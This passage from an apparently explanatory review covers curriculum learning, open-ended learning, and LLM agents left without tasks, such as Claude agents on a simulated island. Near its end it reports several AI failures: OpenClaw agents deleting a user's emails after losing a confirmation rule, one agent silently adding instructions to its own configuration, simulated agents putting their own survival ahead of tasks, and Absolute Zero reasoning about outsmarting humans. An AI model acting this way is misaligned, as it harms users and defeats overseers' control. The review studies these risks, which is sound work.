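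OpenAI had developed ADR for a task that suits it much better. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with a human-like robot hand. ADR gradually widened the ranges of properties such as the cube's size and friction, starting with no variation. On the real hand, the best policy solved an easier scramble in 60% of trials and the hardest scramble in 20%. A policy trained with manually set ranges solved neither. However, each policy had only ten trials, and OpenAI trained the best one for months while also improving the simulator and the network, so the automatic ranges may account for only part of the difference.

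### Robot obstacle courses written by a language model

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, compared a generated curriculum with a human one more directly. Their system, Eurekaverse, trains a four-legged robot to climb, jump and balance its way through obstacle courses. It repeats these steps five times:

1. The language model GPT-4o writes obstacle courses as Python programs. A simple check removes those with impossible heights.
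2. Eight copies of the policy train in parallel, each on its own set of courses.
3. The system tests all eight on every course written so far and usually keeps the best.
4. GPT-4o sees the winner's courses, along with its success rate and other training statistics, and writes variations on them.

The test consisted of 20 new kinds of course, at ten levels of difficulty, that had not been given to GPT-4o. Each course has a series of target points, and the score is the number reached. Eurekaverse's final policy reached nearly two more points than a policy trained on courses that other researchers had designed for the same purpose, and came close to a policy trained directly on the test courses. Training on random ramps and boxes produced no improvement.

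The policy learned quickly on the human-designed courses and did better on them at first, but then levelled off, which Liang and colleagues attributed to the small number of distinct courses. Eurekaverse's first courses were less well made, but later ones adapted to the policy. Results were worse when the policy trained for the same number of steps on only the first set, only the last set, or a set written for maximum variety. They were also worse when GPT-4o was asked for ever harder courses without being shown how the policy was doing. Performance then rose at first but fell as the courses became too difficult for the robot.

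On a real robot, the Eurekaverse policy jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. The policy trained on human-designed courses did worse in most settings and damaged the robot on the ramps, so the team stopped those trials.

Eurekaverse trained eight copies of the policy in parallel, so although each policy's lineage covered 10,000 updates, the run used 80,000 in total. A human-designed baseline should also get to train eight policies and keep the best. The human-designed courses came from work on a robot with much stronger motors, so they may not have suited this one. However, the comparison favored the human curriculum by not counting the effort that went into designing it. A full Eurekaverse run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $15 in language-model fees.

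Which environments a curriculum contains may matter more than their order. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a generated curriculum of six environments with random sequences of six, and with those same sequences sorted from simple to complex. The generated curriculum reached 100% success with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps per environment. The random sequences never matched it, and averaged 63% even with longer training. Sorting them did not make up for unsuitable environments.

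### Language models and easy-to-hard order

The clearest negative results come from language models. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on artificial reasoning problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. One kind of problem describes a chain of people who give each other objects or compare how many they own, and its difficulty is the number of reasoning steps. The models were trained on chains of one to five steps and then tested on chains of up to 18.

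Mordig and colleagues compared random order with four schedules. Two trained on one difficulty level at a time, in rising or falling order, and two trained on a range of levels that gradually grew to include harder or easier ones. Every schedule had the same number of training updates. The table shows the accuracy of four models on chains of at least 11 steps, after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

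| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69% | 75% | 76% |

The order of the training problems made almost no difference, even though training itself made a large difference to some models. The same was true for a second kind of arithmetic problem and for logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. It was also true for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. Since the number of updates was fixed, a model trained with a curriculum might still have reached the same accuracy sooner.

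Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, found larger effects, but no order that was best everywhere. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 worked mathematics problems, sorted by measures such as the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the notation and the model's own uncertainty. The results for sorting by reasoning steps show how much the best order varies (accuracy in percent):

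| Model | Test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

On GSM8K's school problems, all three models did best when training started with the longest solutions, contrary to the usual advice. On the harder MATH problems, two models did best with the shortest solutions first, and the third did best with no order. Each test had 512 problems, so a 3-point difference between two models could easily be chance, but Llama's 10-point gap on GSM8K is unlikely to be.

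Jia and colleagues also sorted problems by p(1 − p), the learnability score, which they measured once before training. Starting with the most learnable problems beat starting with the least learnable in 12 of 15 comparisons, and beat shuffled data in 13. The 15 comparisons used only three base models, so they are not independent. Still, this is the most encouraging result in the study, and it comes from a score based on the model's own ability.

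### Why order sometimes matters a great deal

In the corridor with twenty choices, the right starting points reduced the number of attempts needed from a million to about a hundred. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a curriculum can be essential in one setting and useless in another. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the agent picks a number, with some random variation, and has to learn to pick a hidden target number. With dense rewards, the agent always earns more for being closer, while with sparse rewards it earns almost nothing unless it lands near the target.

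Let d be the agent's starting distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective width, which combines the width of the rewarded zone with the agent's own random variation. The time to get within a small distance ε of the target grows as follows:

dense: time ∝ log(d/ε)

sparse: time ∝ Ei(d²/2) − Ei(ε²/2)

Ei is the exponential integral, which grows roughly like eˣ/x for large x. With ε = 0.1, raising d from 2 to 6 makes learning 37% slower with dense rewards and about 400,000 times slower with sparse ones. A curriculum can save little time in the dense case. In the sparse case, it can keep d small by starting with a wide target and shrinking it as the agent gets closer.

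Vastola and colleagues also describe agents that learn to do nothing. When large actions are penalized for effort, an agent that rarely finds the reward does best by staying still, and small changes to its policy only make its results worse. In their simulations, schedules that began with wide exploration and then narrowed it prevented this, unless the narrowing came too early. Among other things, the model leaves out sequences of actions and a critic that could learn from a few successes, so its numbers do not carry over to real robots.

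The models' starting ability is a plausible explanation for the language-model results. Before any training, the smallest Llama model already solved 95% of one-step chains and 39% of five-step chains, so a random mix of these problems produced useful rewards from the first update. In Matiisen and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, agents that faced only the hardest maze had no such rewards.

### Reordering, adapting and generating

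The two language-model studies tested schedules that people fixed before training, so they provide little evidence about methods that react to the learner. Such a method might draw from a pool of 1,000 problems, of which the model has mastered 400, can sometimes solve 200, and cannot solve the other 400.

Sorting the pool changes when the model sees each problem, but not how much it practises each one. This helps only if the early problems make the later ones solvable. An adaptive method measures the model's success rates during training and focuses practice on whichever 200 problems are useful at the time. In 1,000 attempts, the model would try each of them five times, which speeds up learning but risks memorisation. A generator could instead write 1,000 new problems of the same difficulty. In Frontier Learning, creating new levels by mutation contributed far more than selecting among existing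 ones.

Liu and Chen make the same distinction between methods that improve the generator and their own, which samples from a fixed pool. *SPARD* (2026) criticises static schedules for language models because they ignore the model's growing competence. It instead uses learning progress to adjust the choice of data and the weight of each reward. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive strategies might have changed the outcome of their experiments.

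When rewards are sparse, adapting tasks to the agent's current ability also helps it explore. *CURATE* (Lee, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for agents that must master a difficult set of target tasks where they rarely earn a reward. The algorithm searches for tasks that match the agent's current ability. The reasoning in *Exploration by Exploitation* is the same as for the staged corridor, except that in the corridor a person decided when to move the start.

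### Choosing a method

A small trial can show how much task selection could help. The experimenter draws 200 random tasks, runs the current agent ten times on each, and counts the tasks with both successes and failures. If there are 60, 30% of random practice is useful, and even a perfect teacher could raise that share only about threefold. If there are two, the possible gain is about a hundredfold. The count is a rough guide because it includes tasks that depend on luck and misses the benefit of tasks that prepare the agent for others.

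Training directly on the target task should come first, since some agents don't need a curriculum. When there are many tasks, the next step should be training on random ones, which take no effort to choose and protect against forgetting.

A hand-designed curriculum makes sense when it is obvious what makes a task harder, such as longer numbers or taller stumps, and someone knows which tasks are easiest. It also tends to help early in training, as Oracle and the human-designed robot courses did, so it suits short training runs. It should include some easy tasks until the end of training. It is a poor choice when a new robot or learning algorithm would need a new schedule.

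An automatic method helps most when many tasks are impossible, when difficulty follows no simple order, or when training runs long enough that a fixed schedule no longer suits the learner. ALP-GMM is a sensible first choice if a few numbers can describe each task, and a language model that writes environments is worth trying if describing a task takes a program. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that robotics engineers often have only a limited number of samples of the conditions in which a robot will work. A teacher that targets the whole range of simulated tasks may then devote much of the training to conditions the robot will never meet.

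The approaches also combine well. When Romac and colleagues gave Goal GAN and ADR the location of the easy tracks, both had nearly reached their final performance after 5 million of the 20 million training steps. ALP-GMM also learned faster at first with this information, but the advantage faded later.

In all of these methods, people still make many of the decisions:

| Method | What people supplied |
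|---|---|
| Matiisen and colleagues' teacher in Minecraft | The five kinds of maze, the rewards, the penalty for moving backwards |
| Automatic domain randomisation | The properties to vary, the starting task, the scores at which a range grows or shrinks |
| Eurekaverse | The task description, an example course, the rewards, initial training in walking |
| Frontier Learning | The problem generator, its settings and the answer checker |

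Eurekaverse also used a rule, taken from earlier work, that moves each simulated robot to an easier or harder version of a course depending on how far the robot gets. The human-designed condition used the same rule, so both conditions were partly automatic and partly designed by hand.

The range of possible tasks can matter more than the teacher that picks from it. In Parkour, one body was a chimpanzee that had to swing along the ceiling or from hanging creepers. None of the seven teachers got it to master more than 1% of its test courses on average in 20 million steps. Romac and colleagues then narrowed the range of terrain by hand and removed the deep water. With tasks drawn at random from this smaller range, the chimpanzee mastered more than 6% in half as many steps, and 30% in the best run.

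## What agents do when they are given no task

In every method described so far, something defines progress for the agent, such as a reward, a learnability score or a model that grades its attempts. Even in the autotelic loop, where the agent picks its own goals, training rewards it for reaching them. A few researchers have instead given an already capable language model no task or reward and recorded what it did.

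### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a body on a simulated island to Claude Code, a coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is a column called the Spire. The agent reads the position and shape of every object as text, and it can move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. There is no score. New cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough, but this is not in the instructions.

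Thirteen agents spent 30 hours each on identical copies of the island, with no contact with one another. Each run went as follows:

1. A control program opens the session with the word "Begin".
2. The agent acts until it ends its turn. The program then replies, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
3. Five minutes before the end of each hour, the program tells the agent to update its memory files.
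4. On the hour, the program erases the conversation and restores the island to its starting state. The agent keeps only its folder, which holds a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written.

The model's weights never change, so whatever an agent learns has to be in that folder. (Voyager also learned by storing programs, but its prompt asked for a next task.)

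### Self-imposed challenges

The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns on the ground, and made up sports and small experiments. Agent 1 placed eight cubes in a circle around a monument and tried to hop around the circle without touching the ground. Agent 13 tried to put a cube on each of the island's eleven raised platforms in one session. Agent 9 used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes, which it called a memorial.

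Some agents also changed their own standards. Agent 10 recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds one thrown cube takes to come back down. Its program had been grabbing each cube again just after releasing it. The agent corrected its log, added a pause, and completed ten proper cycles in 30.7 seconds.

The agents started from the same state but developed different habits. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a new one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

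One discovery surprised the researchers. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping and expected it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32.2. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of its body's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still, which had reached 19.6. It tried this, and the cube reached only 16.3. The simulator's code confirms the explanation:

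v_object = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

Here s is the throwing speed, d is the direction of the throw, u is the upward unit vector, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A body rising at 10 metres per second therefore adds 3.5 metres per second to the throw. The researchers did not know about the last term, because a coding model had added it when writing the simulator. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect.

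Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples alone cannot explain such behaviour, since the island was new to the model. That seems right, but the model had plenty of relevant knowledge. In ordinary physics, too, a thrower's motion adds speed to the thrown object, and basketball and bowling are familiar games. The agents had to find out which of these ideas worked on this island.

### Tests after the free time

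The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with one hour for each on a fresh island. They compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents whose memory files contained only the initial instructions.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
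| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

If experience made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. On the last task, two experienced agents built towers of four cubes, shorter than any built by an inexperienced agent.

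To find out what had caused the gains, Cloos and colleagues edited the memory files of three agents. They ran the edited and original versions five times on each task:

- Agent 2's notes explained how to make cubes with the rock. The twelve original cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers. Deleting every mention of the technique cut the agent's average from six towers to two and left its other scores unchanged.
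- Agent 7's notes wrongly stated that placing cubes was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. Deleting this belief significantly raised its score for the tallest tower.
- Agent 1's notes described throwing in mid-jump. Without them, it took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it also got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up.

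These edits are good evidence that the written notes caused particular gains and losses. However, they do not show how much such notes explain across all thirteen agents, because the researchers selected the three agents and the five runs repeat tests of one memory.

Agent 7's error also shows a weakness of learning through notes. An agent that believes a method is useless stops trying it, so it never finds out that the method works. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never climbed a platform in the later tests either.

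### Experience compared with practice

The comparison shows that 30 hours on the island were better than none, but not that free exploration was better than practice, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks with the same memory files and hourly resets. Such a group might have done better on all four tests, or it might have learned one task well and missed the techniques that helped with the others.

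Part of the benefit may be familiarity with the controls. One inexperienced agent had to work out during its test how to word the command for placing a cube. It then discovered the rock technique by itself and built at least five towers within the hour. The tower task also favours agents that have explored, because the researchers gave the rock a hidden property to see whether agents would find it.

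### How much came from the prompt

The agents had no task, but a file in the folder described their personality: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The description also included a love of exploring and learning new things. An agent that follows this description will look for something to do.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, so the personality text was probably not needed to produce it. But these agents still received the repeated message to continue, and their memory files included instructions. Agents were asked to mark each claim in the knowledge file as verified or as a hypothesis, and to note what would confirm or refute it, which may have encouraged them to run experiments. The later tests did not include these five agents.

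The choice of model seems to have mattered more. The researchers kept the personality text and ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded drawing a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. However, each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, and that software may explain part of the difference.

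Even the Claude agents needed frequent prompting. They often ended their turns, and without the hourly resets, they became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops.

### Whether to call it play

Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play that earlier writers had described in people and animals: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the player readily changes or drops. They treat these as descriptions of behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoy anything.

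Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities of agents that ran on the same model, using a fixed list that the researchers made after watching recordings. Another language model searched for episodes of play and found 682 in 23 runs. Its instructions required physical action on the island and allowed it to report no episodes, which guards against counting talk alone as play. But it also read the agents' own descriptions, so if an agent calls four cubes a monument, the model can easily interpret them as symbolic. The Spire ascents and the test scores are firmer evidence because the simulator records them directly.

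In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos went further and argued that the improvement on later tasks is causal evidence that this play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. The memory edits show that useful notes improve performance, but notes from assigned practice could do the same, so the edits do not establish that the mechanisms are shared.

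According to Infobae, Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that the models might really be playing, but that the information in the paper is not enough to confirm it and more evidence is needed about the cognitive processes involved.

### Other agents without an assigned task

Earlier experiments produced less variety. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which could read and write files and run code. Their program told the model to propose a task whenever the user gave none. The model solved its own tasks well but chose stock programming exercises, including a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding perfect squares.

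The model explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. It also repeated tasks it had not recorded. Saving each task with the actions taken and the outcome gave the most varied results. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the model adjusted the next one, but it did not save the request and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues report these as qualitative observations, without a score or a control group.

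Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six larger models, three times each, and told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's closing note in one cycle became its input for the next. The runs fell into three groups:

| What the agent did | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a project | 7 | Designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave repellent scents |
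| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Predicted its own first action in the next cycle, and got it wrong |
| Wrote philosophy about its own nature | 7 | Compared its identity to a jazz improvisation |

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs, and agents running Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of theirs. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session.

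Szeider's agents could only manage their notes and send messages to a human operator, so it is not surprising that many wrote about themselves. The operator also told one agent that the aim was to see what it would do when free to investigate whatever interested it. Szeider considers training on human writing a more plausible explanation for the patterns than self-awareness, and the most plausible one overall.

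In more ordinary settings, agents may do little. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes tests of ten models in public-service scenarios that gave agents access to records but no task. The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or chose their own task in only 18.7%. In about a third of these runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox without context. Agents may infer from an office full of records that somebody else assigns the work, while objects to throw on an island may prompt them to act.

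### A prompted activity and a lasting objective

Choosing an activity when prompted is different from having a lasting objective. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes forming a goal from staying committed to it despite changing circumstances and competing influences. The island experiment is strong evidence that agents can form goals, but it was not designed to test whether they stay committed to them.

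Even a prompt without a task can suggest goals. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world shared by several language-model agents, the default instructions say that an agent has "no set goal" and then list possibilities such as exploring, cooperating and fighting. An agent that then starts exploring has chosen an activity, but it may stick with it only while those instructions remain in its prompt. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that current language models re-create their objectives from the latest prompt instead of carrying them forward.

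Written memory can partly make up for this. Agent 12 kept drawing for 25 sessions because each new session began with the notes from earlier ones. If we count its files as part of the agent, it sustained a project for more than a day. However, nobody tried to interrupt it. A researcher could assign agent 12 an unrelated job for several hours, then send a neutral message and see whether it went back to drawing. A researcher could also keep the notes but slightly reword the prompt. If the drawings stopped, the prompt had been sustaining them.

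A consistent habit is not enough evidence of a goal either. GPT-5 turned free time into projects in all three of Szeider's runs, but the projects differed, so it tended to work in a certain way rather than pursue one outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no established method exists for attributing goals to such agents, and recommends examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. It tested an agent walking to a known target on a grid, which is much easier to interpret than an agent that may have no fixed target.

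Some evidence suggests that agents can have aims that compete with an assigned task. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their task, and even attacked competitors. The shortage may have prompted this behaviour, much as the island's objects prompted games. To tell whether the agents had a lasting objective, a researcher would need to end the shortage and check whether they still neglected the task.

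## Keeping self-chosen goals within bounds

An agent that chooses its own goals may choose harmful ones. How serious this is depends on what the agent is free to choose, which can differ across three layers:

1. The practice goals that the agent sets, such as "stack these two cups".
2. The rule that rewards the agent for setting them, such as learning progress or regret.
3. The objective that the trained policy ends up pursuing.

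Most of the systems described so far let the agent control only the first layer. In Absolute Zero, for example, the language model can write almost any short program as a practice problem, but the researchers fixed the formula for scoring the problems. In early trials, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, but not the tests used to score the hyperagents. The third layer results from training and nobody sets it directly, so people have to infer it from the policy's behavior.

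*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) similarly distinguishes what the designer wants, the incentives the designer builds into the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. Its main example is biological evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction but produced people who want food. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, yet in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

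### A robot that practises with wine glasses

Suppose an engineer wants a household robot to tidy up. The robot prepares by practising in the home, and it picks practice goals in proportion to absolute learning progress:

| Practice goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack plastic cups | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Fold a towel | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 14% |
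| Stack wine glasses | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 83% |

If each failed attempt with the glasses breaks one, 100 practice attempts break about 42. The rule is working as designed, because it counts a broken glass only as a failed attempt.

The engineer could remove wine glasses from the list of goals in the first layer. The engineer could also change the rule in the second layer, for instance by subtracting the average number of breakages per attempt from the progress score. With that penalty, the glasses would score 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and the robot would fold towels instead.

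The third layer can still go wrong. Suppose the engineer also penalises breakages when training the policy, but every breakable object in the home is made of clear glass. The robot may learn to handle transparent things gently and toss everything else into a basket because tossing is quicker. During training, this policy scores as well as one that protects all fragile objects. If somebody later brings home a porcelain vase, a robot with this policy will toss it accurately into the basket because the vase isn't transparent.

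### How a policy learns the wrong goal

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A robot that tried to protect a vase but fumbled it would have the right goal and lack the skill. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. introduced the term in 2022 with examples from reinforcement learning.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return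 may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it meets later, its average falls to 0.1.

Choosing levels by regret can correct this. In a maze where the cheese has moved, the corner policy has a regret of 1, so a generator that maximises regret keeps producing such mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its return is within ε of the best achievable on any mix of levels. The basic proof assumes the policy can see the whole level. In their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too.

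The proof also requires that training can include the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. For the household robot, someone must have included breakable porcelain in the simulator.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work had not studied learnability scores in this setting. These scores may not help, because a mouse that never finds the displaced cheese has a success rate p of zero in those mazes, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the teacher skips them. With the usual estimates of regret, the teacher also skips levels that the agent has never solved, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

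### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension between the creativity of an open-ended search and people's control over it. In ordinary training, the designer rewards the desired result, such as accurate classification, but in an open-ended search, the designer can only guess which conditions will lead to good results, much like someone regulating an economy.

Their examples from biology include both successes and failures. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

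Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that tight control could exclude the best results. Much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, comes from pursuing aims other than reproduction. This is a fair point about evolution, but people are judging its outcome by their own values. Agents that departed from their designer's rule might develop aims that people would not value at all. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a good outcome would be more likely if there were objective moral truths that any rational agent could discover, but philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

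The experiments in earlier sections suggest that the tension does not always arise. OMEGA's gradual switch to the intended goals kept block stacking from deteriorating, and human guidance made novelty search several times faster. Control has greater drawbacks when nobody knows which discoveries will be useful. If the designers of hide-and-seek had banned box riding as soon as it appeared, the hiders would have had no reason to develop their last defence.

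### Is open-endedness necessary?

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system must be open-ended to surpass people across a wide range of tasks. It would have to make discoveries that are not in its training data by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

They define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable:

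novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stops watching will therefore be increasingly surprised, while one who keeps watching will predict better. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness partly overlap. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot supervise it, and by this definition it is no longer open-ended for them either. They regard human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements for any system worth building.

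However, understanding a product does not make it harmless, just as a chemist's perfect understanding of a new poison would not make it safe. The argument also doesn't justify letting an AI system choose its own objective. Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system, and it kept finding new ways to play Go while its objective, winning, never changed. A system could likewise keep making discoveries while working on problems that people had assigned.

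### Is unpredictability dangerous in itself?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before open-ended agents are deployed. They start from the same definition. If a system always goes on to produce something harder to predict, unpredictability is built in, and a safety check made today may not hold for what the system produces later. They also argue, without measuring it, that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse.

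An unpredictable system is dangerous only if some of its possible products are harmful. Enhanced POET generates courses that nobody predicted, but each one is only a profile of ground heights for a simulated walker. Real systems also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Learnability, which is part of the definition, means that further observation improves prediction, and this is a reason to keep repeating safety tests.

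Sheth and colleagues also cite reported incidents involving OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. One agent had been told to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's real inbox, but it lost this instruction when the software condensed its working memory, and it began deleting emails. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was built to seek novelty, so these incidents are better evidence about long-running agents with memory and broad permissions than about open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues present them as early signs of what more open-ended systems might do.

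They accept weaker guarantees in art and games, but recommend tighter limits on exploration in science, robotics and other areas where failures could be severe.

### Which concerns apply in a simulator

| Concern | Practice in a closed simulator | Practice in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets harmful practice goals | Wastes computing time | Can cause damage during practice |
| The rule rewards the wrong thing | The agent exploits faults in the simulator | The agent may exploit real sensors, software or people |
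| The policy learns the wrong objective | Does no harm until someone deploys the policy | Can do harm immediately |
| A safety test goes out of date | Matters when the policy leaves the simulator | Matters all the time |

The claim that self-chosen practice is itself dangerous therefore applies mainly to systems that act in the world. The third layer is a concern in both cases, because a policy keeps its objective when it leaves the simulator. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues expected most near-term risks to arise at that point, since open-ended search in the real world was too expensive. That reasoning still holds for robots but is less reassuring for agents that act through software, where each attempt costs little.

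Absolute Zero lies in between. The model practises only on short programs, but those programs run on a real computer.

### An alarming output from Absolute Zero

At step 132 of training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues logged reasoning that they called an "uh-oh moment". The model's plan for a new problem was to write a ludicrously convoluted function whose output would be extremely difficult to deduce. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

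The aim of outsmarting the solver is close to what the researchers had asked for, though they had not asked for contempt for humans. They instructed the model to propose programs that demand deep reasoning, described these as an IQ test for a "test subject", and listed difficulty among the evaluation criteria. The reward also favoured problems that the solver usually failed.

The output shows that a model can produce hostile reasoning during self-set training, and that people can find it by logging the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues observed several cases and concluded that the method still needs oversight. But a single output cannot show how common such reasoning is, whether training caused it, or whether the model has a lasting aim. Researchers could give the model the same prompt 1,000 times before training and 1,000 times after, and count the hostile statements. They could then ask the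 trained model for easy problems, or give it unrelated work, and check whether the hostility persists.

Tests of behaviour provide better evidence. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran safety benchmarks on Absolute Zero models built on Qwen, before and after training, and found that all of them became less safe. The team then retrained two of the models for 200 steps, tested them every 10 steps and found a clear downward trend in safety. These results do not show that self-set problems caused the decline, since practice on any narrow set of coding problems might weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The right comparison would be a model trained for just as long on human-written problems.

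### Limits on goals and filters on tasks

The simplest safeguard is to leave dangerous goals out of the goal space. Earlier experiments show that such limits can help learning, as when Romac and colleagues narrowed the terrain for their simulated chimpanzee, but these experiments did not measure harm. Limiting the goals also does not rule out side effects. A robot pursuing the goal "cup on the shelf" might knock over glasses on the way, because the goal does not mention them. Goals written as sentences have the advantage of omitting irrelevant details, but they can easily omit the safety of nearby objects too.

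Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether limits work by giving a MAP-Elites search one list of behaviours to find and another to avoid. The search would have to become good at the behaviours on the first list without ever discovering a good version of any behaviour on the second. Sheth and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe, though this could also exclude useful stepping stones.

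Filters act one step later, on each task the agent proposes. For example, Absolute Zero bans certain Python packages, which protects the computer from some harmful code. The ban does not prevent the hostile reasoning, which could accompany a harmless program.

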